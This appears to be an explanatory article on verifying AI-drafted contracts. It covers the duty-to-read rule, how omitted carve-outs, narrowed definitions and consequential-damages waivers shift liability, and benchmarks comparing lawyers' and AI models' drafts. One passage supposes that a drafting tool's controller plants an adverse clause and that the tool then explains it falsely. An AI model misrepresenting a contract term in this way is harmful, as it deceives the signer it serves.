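# Verifying that AI-drafted contracts and legal instruments do what signers believe

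## What a signature commits a person to

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. Most substantial contracts are written, and a written contract is a legal instrument, a document that itself has legal effect once someone signs it. Wills, deeds and powers of attorney are also legal instruments. Until recently people wrote these documents, usually lawyers or people copying a lawyer's form. Language models, AI systems that produce text by predicting it from patterns in a large body of writing, now write many first drafts. The signer (here, the person or organisation the document binds, whether or not they read it) has to find out before signing whether the draft does what they think it does. Signers had the same problem with drafts written by people, but now a complete and fluent contract can be ready to sign without any lawyer having read it.

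### The parts of a contract

Contracts have only a few basic parts. Definitions usually come near the front. A defined term is a capitalised word, such as "Customer" or "Fees", that the contract defines once and uses with the same meaning throughout, so changing one definition changes every clause that relies on it. The obligations follow, and they cover who delivers what and by when, who pays how much, how long the arrangement lasts and how either side can end it.

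Other clauses deal with things going wrong. Remedies are what the injured party can then claim, and much of the bargaining is over limits to them. A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. A carve-out is an exception to a clause, such as a kind of loss to which the cap does not apply. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from stated events. The contract ends with standard clauses, or boilerplate, that set out whose law governs, how to give notice, and how the parties can change the contract. Boilerplate often also includes a statement that the document is the entire agreement. Signers can easily skip this statement, which is meant to make a court disregard whatever the parties told each other beforehand.

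*Toll (FGCT) Pty Limited v Alphapharm Pty Limited* (Gleeson, Gummow and colleagues, 2004) sets out an Australian trucking company's conditions at length. They defined "Customer's Associates" to cover the owner, sender or receiver of the goods and anyone else with an interest in them. Another clause began "Notwithstanding any other clause", so it overrode the rest of the contract, and it freed the carrier from responsibility for loss or damage "by whatever cause". The customer also took on the duty to insure and indemnified the carrier against claims by the Customer's Associates. Together, these clauses meant that the carrier owed nothing for ruined goods, whoever owned them, and that if an owner sued anyway, the customer had to cover the claim.

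### Why the words prevail over private belief

Those conditions came before the High Court of Australia in a dispute over flu vaccine. In early 1999 Richard Thomson, a medical wholesaler, hired the carrier, then called Finemores, to store and transport vaccine that the drug company Alphapharm was buying. The wholesaler's general manager had told Finemores by fax that it was vital to keep the vaccine cold from pick-up to drop-off, and had asked what insurance cover there would be. Finemores replied that it did not insure goods. In February the wholesaler's operations manager signed a two-sided credit application without reading the 15 conditions on the back, despite a printed request just above his signature to do so.

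Two consignments of 28,160 doses then got too cold to use. Alphapharm sued, won A$683,061.86 and kept it on a first appeal, but in 2004 the High Court unanimously ordered it to repay the money. Alphapharm had not signed the form itself, but the court held that the wholesaler had acted as its agent, so the unread form bound them both. *Toll (FGCT) Pty Ltd v Alphapharm Pty Ltd* (2004), the High Court of Australia's short public summary of the case, gives the principle that a signature binds a party despite its "not taking the trouble to read the document".

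Clarke and Kapnoullas, in *When is a Signed Document Contractual?*, trace the rule to the earlier English case of L'Estrange v Graucob, where Lord Justice Scrutton called it "wholly immaterial" whether the signing party had read the document. American lawyers speak of a duty to read, which means that a signer who does not read bears the consequences, although nobody enforces the duty as such.

The rule rests on the objective theory of contract. Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' *Toll (FGCT) Pty Ltd v Alphapharm Pty Ltd* (2004) reprints the paragraph of the judgment that states the test, which is what each party's words and conduct would have led a reasonable person in the other party's position to believe. The carrier could see a signature under a request to read the conditions, but not what the manager privately supposed they said. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin lists some exceptions, such as the other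 side misrepresenting the terms or taking steps to stop the signer from discovering a mistake, but the signer generally has to prove such conduct, and can do so only after the damage is done.

Just reading the conditions might not have helped much. After the first consignment failed, Alphapharm's planning manager got a copy and read it. The conditions included the clause that would later defeat a claim of more than half a million dollars, but he testified that they gave him no cause for concern. This may be because Alphapharm had its own insurance and the terms were common in refrigerated transport.

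The signer of an AI-drafted contract may have a written record of what they wanted, namely the prompt they typed into the model, but a court might not consider it. The parol evidence rule restricts the use of earlier negotiations and letters to change or interpret a written contract. *Prompts and Large Language Models* (Wang, 2024) finds it unclear whether the rule applies to prompts, and argues that parties should keep them in case of a dispute, or even agree on them and attach them to the contract. Keeping them is easy, but a signer who types "no automatic renewal" and then signs a contract that renews automatically should not count on the prompt to undo the clause.

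Some lawyers doubt that the old rules fit at all. *Artificial Incompetence?*, a law student's note from 2026, describes a hypothetical in which two people without legal training ask ChatGPT to write up their deal, read the result without understanding its legal language, and sign. One answer in the note is that they arguably have a contract, because they, and not the software, assented at the end. The other is that the software did so much of the work that they never really agreed on the terms. The first answer looks stronger under the objective test, since a signer who half-understands a lawyer's draft is in much the same position, and courts routinely hold such signers to their contracts. The one real difference is that neither of the two people wrote the terms or relied on their exact wording, so a court would have less reason to protect either one's reading against the other's.

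### How a language model drafts

A language model drafts by continuing text. It is trained on a vast body of writing to predict which words are likely to come next, then trained further to respond to instructions. When a user enters a prompt such as "draft a two-year software services agreement", the model generates the contract piece by piece, with each piece depending on the prompt and the text so far. Tools for lawyers can also add precedents (clauses from earlier deals) to the model's input, or start from a template whose gaps the model fills. Some products Wang describes suggest wording from a law firm's own bank of documents, and a model can also compare a new clause with a trusted "control" clause.

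A contract has to settle many points that the user never thought to put in the prompt. On those points, the draft tends to follow what is usual in similar documents or what the precedent contained. For example, a prompt that doesn't mention renewal can produce a renewal clause because many service contracts have one. Wang warned that such drafts can be grammatically sound and still not operate as intended. Models have become far more capable since 2024, and a good one may now generate a question about the missing point, but it still has no access to facts or wishes that nobody has given it.

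### Who uses these drafts

Many lawyers now use AI. In Texas, the share of attorneys using it rose from 30% in 2024 to 62% in 2026, according to the State Bar of Texas' *Texas Attorneys' AI Use More Than Doubled Since 2024* (2026). Among those users, the general-purpose ChatGPT was about twice as common as the leading specialist legal tool. Other surveys report higher use. LawSites' *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) reports nearly seven in ten among more than 1,300 legal professionals, and Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) reports 83% among lawyers. The samples differ, so the gaps between these figures matter little.

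Those numbers cover every kind of legal work. The best figure for contracts comes from the Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), in which 49% of the legal professionals who use generative AI said they use it to draft contracts, behind legal research (80%) and document review (74%). Thomson Reuters sells legal AI and so may have an interest in reporting high use, but about half of current users is a plausible figure.

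Evidence on people without a lawyer is patchier. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, estimates in *Main Street Entrepreneurship, Powered by ChatGPT* (Wadman, 2026) that at least 4 million people used the chatbot in March 2026 to plan, start or run a business, and that legal and compliance questions made up 10% of that use. LegalZoom, which sells legal services, surveyed 1,000 American founders and owners for *AI and Entrepreneurship in 2026* (2026). Nearly a third used AI for legal and company-formation tasks or would consider it, and only 38% ruled it out for decisions with high legal or financial risk.

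In Britain, the legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people between December 2025 and January 2026. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 16.3% of those with a recent legal dispute had asked a chatbot about it, and that help with drafting was among the most frequent requests in the conversations users shared. Of the chatbot users, 33.9% had also gone to a solicitor, compared with 44.6% of the others. People are warier about wills. The *2026 Estate Planning Report* (LoCastro, 2026), a survey of 5,000 American adults for a company that sells estate planning, found that 30% trust AI more than a human attorney for guidance, but only 5% would let it create the documents without an attorney's review.

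None of these surveys counts signed contracts, so they don't show how many people have already signed terms that a chatbot wrote. Experts told Keating and Gosling (2026), in *AI in Legal Services*, that people now use tools like ChatGPT to check contracts and that clients bring AI-generated documents to lawyers. The Legal Services Board, the regulator for England and Wales, points out in *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* that people who use these tools without consulting a lawyer may have no professional oversight and no established complaints process.

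### What the signer wants, believes and gets

Suppose a small firm is about to buy software services for two years at $10,000 a month, $240,000 in all, under a contract that a language model has drafted. Before looking at the draft, the owner writes an intent list, a plain-language list of what the firm wants the document to do:

1. A liability cap of 12 months' fees ($120,000), with a carve-out that leaves liability for data breaches unlimited.
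2. Exit on 60 days' notice.
3. No automatic renewal.
4. No reuse of the firm's data, by the vendor or by anyone else.

The list is short because the firm has already made some concessions. It accepts that most failures, however bad, will cost the vendor no more than half the contract price, but it does not accept that limit for a leak of its data. Because of the exit right, the firm is committed at any moment to about $20,000 in further fees, however much of the two years remains.

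There are now three things to compare: what the owner wants, what the owner believes the document says, and what the document does. They can match or differ in several ways, as the data-breach item shows.

| What the owner wants | What the owner believes it says | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited liability | Unlimited liability | Unlimited liability | The document is sound on this point |
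| Unlimited liability | A $120,000 cap | A $120,000 cap | A concession, made knowingly |
| Unlimited liability | Unlimited liability | A $120,000 cap | An adverse term |

An adverse term is a term, or the absence of one, that leaves the signer worse off than they believe. A firm that knows about the cap can bargain, buy insurance or walk away. A firm that does not know will sign, and under the rule in the vaccine case its belief will count for very little. (The "does" column is itself partly a forecast. Where the wording is unclear, it means what a court would most likely decide.)

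A contract can differ from what its signer believes it says in four main ways. The simplest is an error, such as a draft that says 90 days when the firm asked for 60, or a carve-out that cites the wrong clause number. Omissions are harder to see. The draft might forbid the vendor to reuse the firm's data but never mention the vendor's subcontractors, and an owner who checks each sentence will find no mistakes.

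A draft is slanted if its terms consistently favor one party, whether or not anyone intended it. If the model worked from contracts that vendors' lawyers wrote, the notice period may be long, the cap low and the carve-outs few. Each clause would look normal for the trade, so a reader would notice the slant only by comparing the draft with one written for a customer.

Someone may also insert a term deliberately, expecting the signer to miss it. It could be the vendor, an employee with a grudge or a side deal, or whoever controls the drafting tool. A similar clause can get there by mistake. *Artificial Incompetence?* gives the example of an overworked lawyer who accidentally puts a clause into a contract, which both parties then sign without knowing it is there. A reviewer who finds a stray data-sharing clause in the software contract cannot tell from the clause alone whether it was planted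 or accidental. If it was accidental, the owner can reasonably ask the drafting tool to recheck it, but if whoever controls the tool planted it, the tool's explanation of the clause may also be false.

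## How a few words change what a contract does

An adverse term is seldom long. It can be a single changed number or short word that leaves the page looking much the same. *Four Small Words That Start Contract Disputes* (Walter, 2026) compares two clauses on ending a contract with thirty days' notice. "May" gives the company a choice, while "shall" arguably requires it to end the contract. "And" can also cause disputes. If a buyer may cancel when the seller fails to deliver the goods and provide the certificates, the parties could end up in court over whether missing certificates alone are enough to cancel.

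To see what such changes do to money, suppose the software contract contains this wording:

> "Data Breach" means any unauthorised access to Customer Data held by the Vendor or its subcontractors.
>
> 8.1 The Vendor's total liability under this Agreement shall not exceed twelve months' Fees.
>
> 8.2 Clause 8.1 does not apply to liability for a Data Breach.

The liability cap in clause 8.1 comes to $120,000, and clause 8.2 contains the carve-out. Hackers get into the firm's data, and the leak costs the firm $500,000 in investigation, notices to its customers and business from customers who leave. If the vendor broke its security obligations and has the money, the firm recovers the full $500,000.

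### Changes to the cap and its exceptions

Without clause 8.2, the cap covers data breaches along with everything else, and the firm recovers $120,000. The owner could easily miss the omission, because clause 8.1 still makes sense and a cap of a year's fees is normal for the trade. In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (Narayanan and Singh, 2026), four lightweight language models drafted thousands of clauses. Even the best model sometimes limited the provider's liability to the fees paid under the agreement, with no exception for confidentiality, fraud or infringement of intellectual property. The strongest current models may do better.

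The base of a cap is the amount the parties calculate it from. If "twelve months' Fees" becomes "one month's Fees" and clause 8.2 is missing, the firm recovers $10,000 for the data breach. With clause 8.2 in place, the data breach would escape the cap, but the firm would still recover only $10,000 for an outage that cost it $100,000. A reader checking that the contract has a cap will find one, and may not work out the amount.

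The wording in Narayanan and Singh's example, "fees paid under this agreement", more subtly changes what the cap is calculated from. After three monthly payments the cap would be $30,000, and it would reach the $120,000 the owner had in mind only after a full year.

A narrower definition can have the same effect without any change to clause 8. Without the words "or its subcontractors", the definition of "Data Breach" no longer covers a leak at the company that hosts the vendor's servers, so the cap applies again and the firm can recover at most $120,000. An owner who checks the data-breach item in the liability clauses will find exactly the words they hoped for, because the change is several pages earlier.

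Schnucks, an American grocery chain, and its card payment processors fought over a definition after hackers accessed its customers' card data in 2012 and 2013. Card network rules allowed the networks to charge card-issuing banks' losses to the processors, who withheld part of Schnucks' daily card takings to cover those charges. The liability clause, quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's decision in *Schnuck Markets, Inc. v. First Data Merchant Data Services Corp* (2015), capped what Schnucks owed at $500,000, except for "third party fees" and "fees, fines or penalties". The processors argued that the exception covered the banks' losses.

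The contract defined "Third Party Fees" in a separate document, in a section about the price of processing services, and the examples there did not mention data breaches. The processors lost in the trial court and on appeal. Justia's summary of the appeal, *Schnuck Markets, Inc. v. First Data Merchant Services Corp* (2017), explains that the charges were neither third party fees nor fines or penalties, so the cap applied. According to Frost Brown Todd's *When Contract Boilerplate Matters*, the trial court also pointed out that the drafter knew about this kind of loss and could have listed it as an exception.

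The same contract shows the effect of "notwithstanding", the word that let one clause override the rest in the vaccine carrier's conditions. The processor's operating procedures, which formed part of the contract, required Schnucks to pay all losses from a data breach and specifically listed "Issuer reimbursements". Anyone who read only that page would have expected Schnucks to pay everything. But the cap applied "notwithstanding anything" to the contrary in the main agreement or its addenda, so Schnucks owed no more than $500,000 for the banks' losses. Another "notwithstanding" clause raised the limit to $3 million for breaches of the data security section, but the processors didn't benefit from it because they had not raised the point in time.

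If clause 8.1 of the software contract opened with "Notwithstanding any other clause", the vendor could argue that the cap overrode the carve-out. The firm could answer that nobody writes an exception that never applies, and it might well win, but it would have to argue over $380,000 it had thought was safe. Readers tend to pass over the phrase because it is common and because its effect depends on clauses that may be many pages away.

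A cross-reference can be wrong by a single digit. Suppose someone adds a clause early in the draft, so that the cap moves from 8.1 to 9.1, but the carve-out still reads "Clause 8.1 does not apply". Taken literally, the carve-out now switches off an unrelated clause and leaves the cap in force. A court may correct an obvious slip, but the firm would have to persuade it that this was one. Few people check every number, and a wrong one doesn't make the clause read any less smoothly. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) tested language models on thousands of contracts they had altered to include faults such as broken cross-references, omissions and shifting definitions.

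Here is what each version of the wording would mean for the firm after a $500,000 breach:

| Wording | The firm recovers | The firm bears |
|---|---|---|
| As intended | $500,000 | $0 |
| No carve-out | $120,000 | $380,000 |
| No carve-out, cap of one month's fees | $10,000 | $490,000 |
| No carve-out, cap of fees paid, breach after three payments | $30,000 | $470,000 |
| Definition without subcontractors, leak at a subcontractor | $120,000 | $380,000 |
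| "Notwithstanding" before the cap, if the vendor's reading wins | $120,000 | $380,000 |
| Carve-out that cites the wrong clause, taken literally | $120,000 | $380,000 |

### Terms near the back of the contract

Some adverse terms leave the amounts alone but change who the other party is or how long the deal lasts. If the vendor "may assign this Agreement without consent", it could transfer the contract to a competitor, which would then hold the firm's data, or to a company with no money. A transfer to a company with no money also matters for the data-breach item, since unlimited liability is worth only what the vendor can pay. Assignment clauses are usually in the boilerplate, which an owner who has just spent an hour on price and liability is unlikely to read carefully.

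A contract can also give rights to people who never sign it. One common clause extends the liability cap to the vendor's subcontractors, so the firm can't get around the cap by suing the hosting company directly. Another lets "the Vendor and its Affiliates" use the customer's data. An affiliate is normally a company under the same ownership, but a contract can define it differently. In one of Roy Choudhury and colleagues' sample alterations, "Affiliate" changes from a company under at least 51% common ownership to any company with a "strategic partnership" with either party. Under that definition, almost any business the vendor worked with could use the firm's data, even though the owner had asked that nobody reuse it.

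Owners miss these rights because they read a contract as a list of what the two sides owe each other, and the contract often doesn't name the outsiders. The purpose can also sound harmless. Narayanan and Singh give "Provider may use submitted content to improve services" as an example of problematic wording, because it doesn't distinguish ordinary usage analysis from training a model or selling a product.

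The cost of automatic renewal is easier to calculate. A typical clause renews the contract for another term of the same length unless one side gives notice at least 90 days before the end. The owner sees "two years" in the first line of the clause, notes the end date and stops reading. By the time that date approaches, the notice deadline at about month 21 has passed, and the firm is bound for two more years and another $240,000. The person who signed may have left the firm by then.

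### Clauses that are harmless apart

The firm's right to leave on 60 days' notice should prevent most of that loss, because once someone spots the renewal, the firm can give notice and pay only about $20,000 more. But suppose the exit clause lets the customer leave on 60 days' notice "during the Initial Term". Those words would do no harm in a contract that ended after two years, and the renewal clause would do little harm if the exit right continued into the renewal. Together, they prevent the firm from leaving during the two-year renewal, so it owes the full $240,000.

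An owner who checks clauses one at a time against the intent list would probably catch the renewal, since "no automatic renewal" is on the list. They would be less likely to catch the problem with the exit clause, because it gives the 60 days they asked for. If they then accepted the renewal as a small concession because they thought they could always leave, they would underestimate its cost by $220,000.

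In a case about a stolen mailing list, a similar combination left a customer with nothing because one clause waived consequential damages. Lawyers divide losses from a broken contract into direct damages, roughly the value of what the other side promised but did not deliver, and consequential damages, the further losses that follow from the breach. Many contracts bar both sides from recovering consequential damages. Data Protection Report's *Recent case highlights the dangers of consequential damage waivers in IT contracts* (2016) observes that buyers of IT services often concentrate on the liability cap and overlook the waiver, perhaps because it looks like boilerplate that only excludes speculative claims.

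Leading Market Technologies stored a list of 495,591 addresses with Silverpop, which ran an email marketing service. In November 2010, hackers got into the accounts of 110 Silverpop customers, including Leading Market. Leading Market sued Silverpop, arguing that the list's sale value had dropped to zero. The contract required Silverpop to keep the list confidential, and it exempted claims for breach of confidentiality from the liability cap. Anyone checking the cap would have concluded that the customer was well protected.

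The claim failed anyway. In *Silverpop Systems, Inc. v. Leading Market Technologies, Inc.* (2016), the Eleventh Circuit adopted the trial court's reasoning that the parties had contracted for email marketing, not for safe storage of a list. Direct damages would therefore be the value of the marketing service. The lost value of the list was a consequential loss, which the waiver barred. The customer also argued that the waiver had lapsed when the contract ended, because the contract did not list it among the sections that would survive. The court disagreed because, on that reading, even the choice of governing law would have lapsed.

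Suppose the software contract also had a clause 8.3 saying "Neither party is liable for consequential damages." Such a clause is common, applies to both sides and protects the firm from some claims too. Clause 8.2 would still give the owner the exception they asked for, but only to clause 8.1. If a court followed the Silverpop reasoning, it would treat the contract as one for software, classify most or all of the $500,000 as consequential, and award the firm little or nothing, which is worse than the $120,000 it would get under an ordinary cap with no carve-out or waiver. Changing clause 8.2 to "Clauses 8.1 and 8.3 do not apply" would fix the problem, and Data Protection Report recommends an exception of this kind even where the cap already has one.

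The waiver alone causes the harm here, and the carve-out only makes it harder to notice. Another court might draw the line between direct and consequential losses elsewhere, because judges find the distinction hard to apply. But Silverpop is not the only such decision, and suppliers can lose money this way as well as customers. Orrick (2019) describes a case in which a merchant had promised to indemnify its payment processor, and card networks then charged the processor for the merchant's data breaches. A federal appeals court held that the charges were consequential damages and that a limit on the indemnity excluded them.

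Clause-by-clause reading misses such combinations because the fault lies in how the clauses interact. A contract with 40 clauses has 780 possible pairs, and nobody will check them all. But the clauses in most pairs are unrelated, so a reader can make more progress by picking one event, such as a data breach, and following it through every clause that affects who pays.

### Terms that are not there

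A missing term is harder to notice than a questionable one on the page, because the reader has to know already what the contract should contain. Signers who rely on a language model for the draft often don't. A redline, which marks every change from an earlier version, will show that someone deleted clause 8.2, but it can't show that the first draft left out a needed term. Vague wording can also hide an omission. Narayanan and Singh describe a clause requiring "commercially reasonable safeguards" for customer information, which sounds protective but could leave out any duty to tell the customer about a breach.

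When a contract omits a term, general law fills the gap, sometimes at great cost. In 1983 Perini, a construction company, agreed to manage the renovation of the Sands casino hotel in Atlantic City for a fee of $600,000 plus expenses. The owner wanted a showy glass facade finished before the summer of 1984 to draw people in, but the contract set no completion date. By Perini's account, the facade and the new entrance were not substantially complete until the end of August, and in December the owner moved to end the contract. Arbitrators voted two to one to order Perini to pay more than $14.5 million for the casino's lost profits, about 24 times its fee.

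Perini argued that it had never agreed to pay lost profits, since the contract listed several remedies and lost profits were not among them. It also argued that it would not have accepted such a risk for $600,000. The New Jersey Supreme Court rejected the argument in *Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino, Inc.* (O'Hern, 1992). Under a rule from the English case of *Hadley v Baxendale*, a party that breaks a contract owes the losses it had reason to foresee when it made the contract, unless the contract provides otherwise. The arbitrators had enough evidence that Perini knew how much the summer season mattered. The court suggested that Perini might have bargained for a clause that ruled out damages for delay or fixed their amount in advance.

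In *Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino, Inc.*, the court asked only whether the arbitrators' view of the law was reasonably debatable, not whether Perini owed the $14.5 million, and it said the size of the award troubled it. Stein dissented in part because more than $4 million of the award was for the period after the project was substantially complete. Even on that view, Perini would have owed about $10 million. The court later overruled that standard of review in *Tretina Printing, Inc. v. Fitzpatrick and Associates, Inc.*, but this did not affect the rule that foreseeable losses are recoverable when the contract is silent.

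Roy Choudhury and colleagues attribute the $14.5 million to the omission of a waiver of consequential damages. The majority opinion does not list a waiver among the clauses Perini could have sought, but one would probably have barred the claim, because lost profits are consequential damages. According to McElroy, Deutsch, Mulvaney & Carpenter's *The Timeless Lessons of Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*, the American Institute of Architects responded to the case by adding a mutual waiver to its widely used standard conditions in 1997.

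Perini needed the kind of clause that defeated the claim by Silverpop's customer. A human or machine reviewer who flags every contract without a waiver of consequential damages would give good advice to a builder but bad advice to a firm buying software. Before deciding that a term is missing, the reviewer has to know which side the signer is on and what the signer wants to happen if things go wrong.

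## How often human and AI drafts contain errors

An error rate for AI drafts means little without one for human drafts. Spellbook, which sells software that checks contracts, recently published a figure in *Humans Hallucinate Too. 60% of SEC-Filed Contracts Contain Errors*. It ran its software on 3,019 contracts that more than 500 public companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The filings go back to 2005, so people almost certainly wrote most of these contracts without a language model, and all of them had been negotiated and signed.

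### Mistakes in signed contracts

About 60% of the contracts had at least one "issue", and the total was 3,661, or 1.2 per contract. An issue was anything a careful lawyer would want to look at before signing, such as an undefined term, a broken cross-reference, a contradiction or an ambiguity. This category is broader than "errors", the word used in the title, and many of the issues were minor.

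Only 94 issues got Spellbook's highest severity grade, for mistakes that change the agreement's meaning in a substantially negative way for at least one party. Spellbook's summary gives the rate as "one in 40" right after a sentence about contracts, but the counts show that it is one in 40 issues. *Analysis of over 3,000 contracts finds 60 percent had drafting errors* (Carolino, 2026) also reports it as one in 40 issues. There were about 3 of these issues per 100 contracts overall, 12 per 100 agreements to buy a company's shares or assets, and 2 per 100 licence and service agreements, the kind the small firm is about to sign.

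Spellbook gives the example of a mining company's loan agreement that set the borrowing limit at $1,560,000 in words and $1,750,000 in figures. Spellbook says the contract gives a court no clear answer, but that is probably too strong, because courts have dealt with this mistake before. In *Charles R. Tips Family Trust v. PB Commercial LLC* (Texas Court of Appeals, 2015), the loan documents put the amount at "one million seven thousand" dollars in words and $1,700,000 in figures. The company that had taken over the loan won at trial, but the appeal court held that the words controlled, so the loan was for $1,007,000 rather than $1,700,000. Under the same rule, the mining company could borrow up to $1,560,000. If the two sides had agreed on $1,750,000, the company would have to prove that in court to borrow the other $190,000.

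Other examples resemble the errors that could occur in the software contract. A purchase agreement had a provision sending every dispute to the Texas courts, immediately followed by one sending every dispute to arbitration. A loan agreement charged a higher interest rate after default without stating the rate. A technology company's bonds started to earn interest on the day they matured, thirty years too late. Lawyers on both sides missed all of these errors, presumably because each sentence reads well enough on its own.

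Spellbook used its own product to find the mistakes and has a commercial reason to find many. It doesn't report how many of the 3,661 flags a lawyer confirmed. It calls its figures a minimum because it ran the software in a cautious mode and ignored anything that depended on a missing attachment, but any false alarms would inflate those figures. The examples are enough to show that expensive lawyers let serious mistakes through, though the exact rate is less certain.

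The count has a larger gap for signers because Spellbook looked only for mistakes visible in the document itself, not at whether a company had given away more than it should. A $120,000 cap with no carve-out for data breaches would count as clean because it contains no contradiction or undefined term. The 2 or 3 contracts in 100 are those with serious mistakes in the text itself, and the share with an adverse term could be much higher.

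### Lawyers and AI tools on the same tasks

A first draft has not yet had the review that those signed contracts went through. In September 2025, LegalBenchmarks.ai, a group founded by the lawyer Anna Guo, published *Benchmarking Humans & AI in Contract Drafting*. The study compared first drafts by lawyers and by 13 AI tools on the same 30 tasks, which came from practising lawyers and ranged from standard clauses to unusual commercial arrangements. LawSites reports that the human drafters were in-house commercial lawyers with ten years' experience on average.

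The lawyers produced a reliable first draft 56.7% of the time, and the AI tools did so 57% of the time. The best lawyer reached 70%, the best tool (Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) 73.3%, and the weakest tool 44%. Tools built for lawyers were no more reliable than general-purpose chatbots.

"Reliable" had a fairly strict meaning, which HumanSignal's *How Legalbenchmarks.ai Built a Domain-Specific AI Benchmark* describes. (HumanSignal sells the software that the researchers used for the grading.) Each draft got a pass or a fail on three points:

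- whether it followed the instructions without silently assuming anything
- whether all the material facts were correct, with nothing made up
- whether it applied the right legal principles and terms

The researchers scored usefulness to a lawyer separately. Two language models graded the drafts first, after the researchers had adjusted the models' instructions to match experts' verdicts on sample drafts. A legal expert decided any case where the models disagreed, but verdicts they agreed on stood unless a spot check caught a mistake. If both models tended to miss a particular kind of fault, many instances of it could have gone undetected.

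The sample is also small. On 30 tasks, a score of 73.3% is 22 passes and 70% is 21, so if the best lawyer did every task, first and second place differ by one draft. Chance alone typically moves a score on 30 tasks by about eight points. The study supports the claim that the better tools of 2025 were about as reliable as experienced lawyers on short drafting tasks, but it doesn't show which were ahead. The published range of scores may also make the tools look slightly better than they were, because Artificial Lawyer's *AI Tools Sometimes Better Than Human Lawyers* notes that some companies took part and then withdrew or asked not to be named.

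The kinds of mistake are more informative than the averages. In one task that called for a 10% penalty, every AI tool copied the number correctly, but one lawyer wrote 9%. Another task required combining a template, a term sheet and some emails, with the company's details in a screenshot. Only the human lawyer got all of those details into the contract. According to LawSites, the lawyers were also better at working out what the client wanted and avoiding unnecessary concessions to the other side.

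When a requested clause carried a high legal risk, such as a penalty that a New York court might refuse to enforce, the specialist tools attached a warning to 83% of their drafts, the general-purpose tools to 55%, and the lawyers to none. A lawyer might raise the risk in a phone call or covering email, which a test of written drafts would miss. But a person who drafts with a chatbot and no lawyer will get the warning only if the chatbot writes it and the person reads it.

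When lawyers used AI, 61.5% of their first drafts had no material fault, according to Artificial Lawyer, which leaves nearly four in ten with one. That is better than either group alone, but with thirty tasks the gain of about five points could be luck. It is also smaller than one might hope if people and machines make such different mistakes. A lawyer who checked a tool's work thoroughly should catch the missing company details, and the tool would never have written 9%.

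### Scoring a clause by its worst defect

Narayanan and Singh tested four lightweight models, which supplied several of the faulty clauses in the last section, on a much larger set of tasks. They chose 22 types of clause, from confidentiality and indemnity to jurisdiction, and 34 ways a clause can fail, such as being unenforceable, incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistent with the rest of the contract. They wrote a prompt for each combination for three kinds of contract (between businesses, with consumers and with government), which made 2,244 prompts. Four models would have produced 8,976 clauses, but one model failed to produce some of its share.

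Each clause then got nine scores from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (void, illegal or very likely to end in court). They cover legal soundness, clarity, completeness, fit with the scenario, regulatory compliance, allocation of risk, coherence with the rest of the contract, formal drafting quality, and stability when the prompt changes. The usual way to combine such scores is to average them. Narayanan and Singh took the worst one instead:

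> R(x) = max { s(d, x) : d in D }

Here x is the clause, D is the set of nine dimensions together with any critical failures, s(d, x) is the score of the clause on dimension d, and R(x) is its final risk level.

Suppose the software contract's liability cap, which lacks the data-breach carve-out, scores a perfect 1 on eight dimensions and a 4 on allocation of risk. The average is 12 divided by 9, or about 1.3, which looks nearly flawless. The maximum score, 4, better reflects the harm to a firm that has just lost $380,000, because good grammar in the rest of the clause doesn't reduce the loss.

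By this measure 23.9% of the clauses were ready to use, 16.8% were generally safe, 36.3% were ambiguous or risky, and 22.9% were problematic or possibly unenforceable. Only seven clauses got the worst score. The models differed a good deal:

| Model | Ready to use | Problematic or worse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 42.6% | 12.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 13.3% | 25.5% |
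| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 9.3% | 27.9% |

Consumer contracts had the highest share of problematic clauses, at 27.2%, compared with 22.0% in contracts between businesses and 19.3% in contracts with government. The typical problem in consumer contracts was a clause that pushed too much risk onto the customer, through sweeping disclaimers, a right for the company to change the terms on its own, or weak remedies. Consumer law often forbids such terms, so both the company and the customer may wrongly believe the clause is enforceable. Contracts between businesses more often had poorly drafted caps and vague exceptions to indemnities, which are the clauses small firms care about most.

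These numbers have some problems. Narayanan and Singh's text gives the total as 8,956 clauses, while their risk table and conclusion give 8,869. The difference is about 1% and changes nothing important. The scoring method matters more. Three language models scored each clause and then ranked one another's answers with the names removed, and the top-ranked answer became the final score. One of the three, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was also being tested. It finished last, so its scoring doesn't seem to have favored its own results. People reviewed about 10% of the clauses, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed with the models.

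Taking the maximum also makes the result sensitive to false alarms. If a judge wrongly gives a sound clause a 4 one time in 50 on each of the nine dimensions, and these errors are independent, about 17% of sound clauses will be rated problematic. The method therefore produces some of the crowding in the middle and upper levels that Narayanan and Singh treat as support for scoring by the worst defect. Scoring this way is still right for a signer, but it needs more careful judges than averaging does.

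The prompts also contained deliberate traps, so an ordinary request would probably produce fewer bad clauses. But a contract has many clauses, and the signer needs all of them to work. If each clause independently had the best model's 12.8% chance of being problematic, only about a quarter of ten-clause contracts would have no problematic clauses. Real faults tend to cluster, so the true share would be higher, but still well below the 87.2% of individual clauses that have no problem.

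### Leading models on longer work

All four models are small, cheap versions that companies offer for high-volume work. The strongest models have been tested on a harder benchmark, the Legal Agent Benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey. A model receives a folder of documents and an instruction, works through the files with software tools, and produces the finished document. Legal experts wrote criteria for each task, covering the facts, conclusions, citations and structure that a good answer needs. A model passes a task only if its document meets every criterion, which is the worst-defect rule applied to the whole document.

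*Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported the first scores in May, when the best model passed 7.1% of the tasks. Scores have risen since. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 leads with 20.8% on Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, which covers 120 private tasks in 24 areas of law. Google's Gemini 4 Argon leads with 27.1% in a separate run, Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026). The two organisations' scores are not comparable because they use different judges and rules. Some of the rise since May may also come from Harvey removing 17 criteria that no model could have met.

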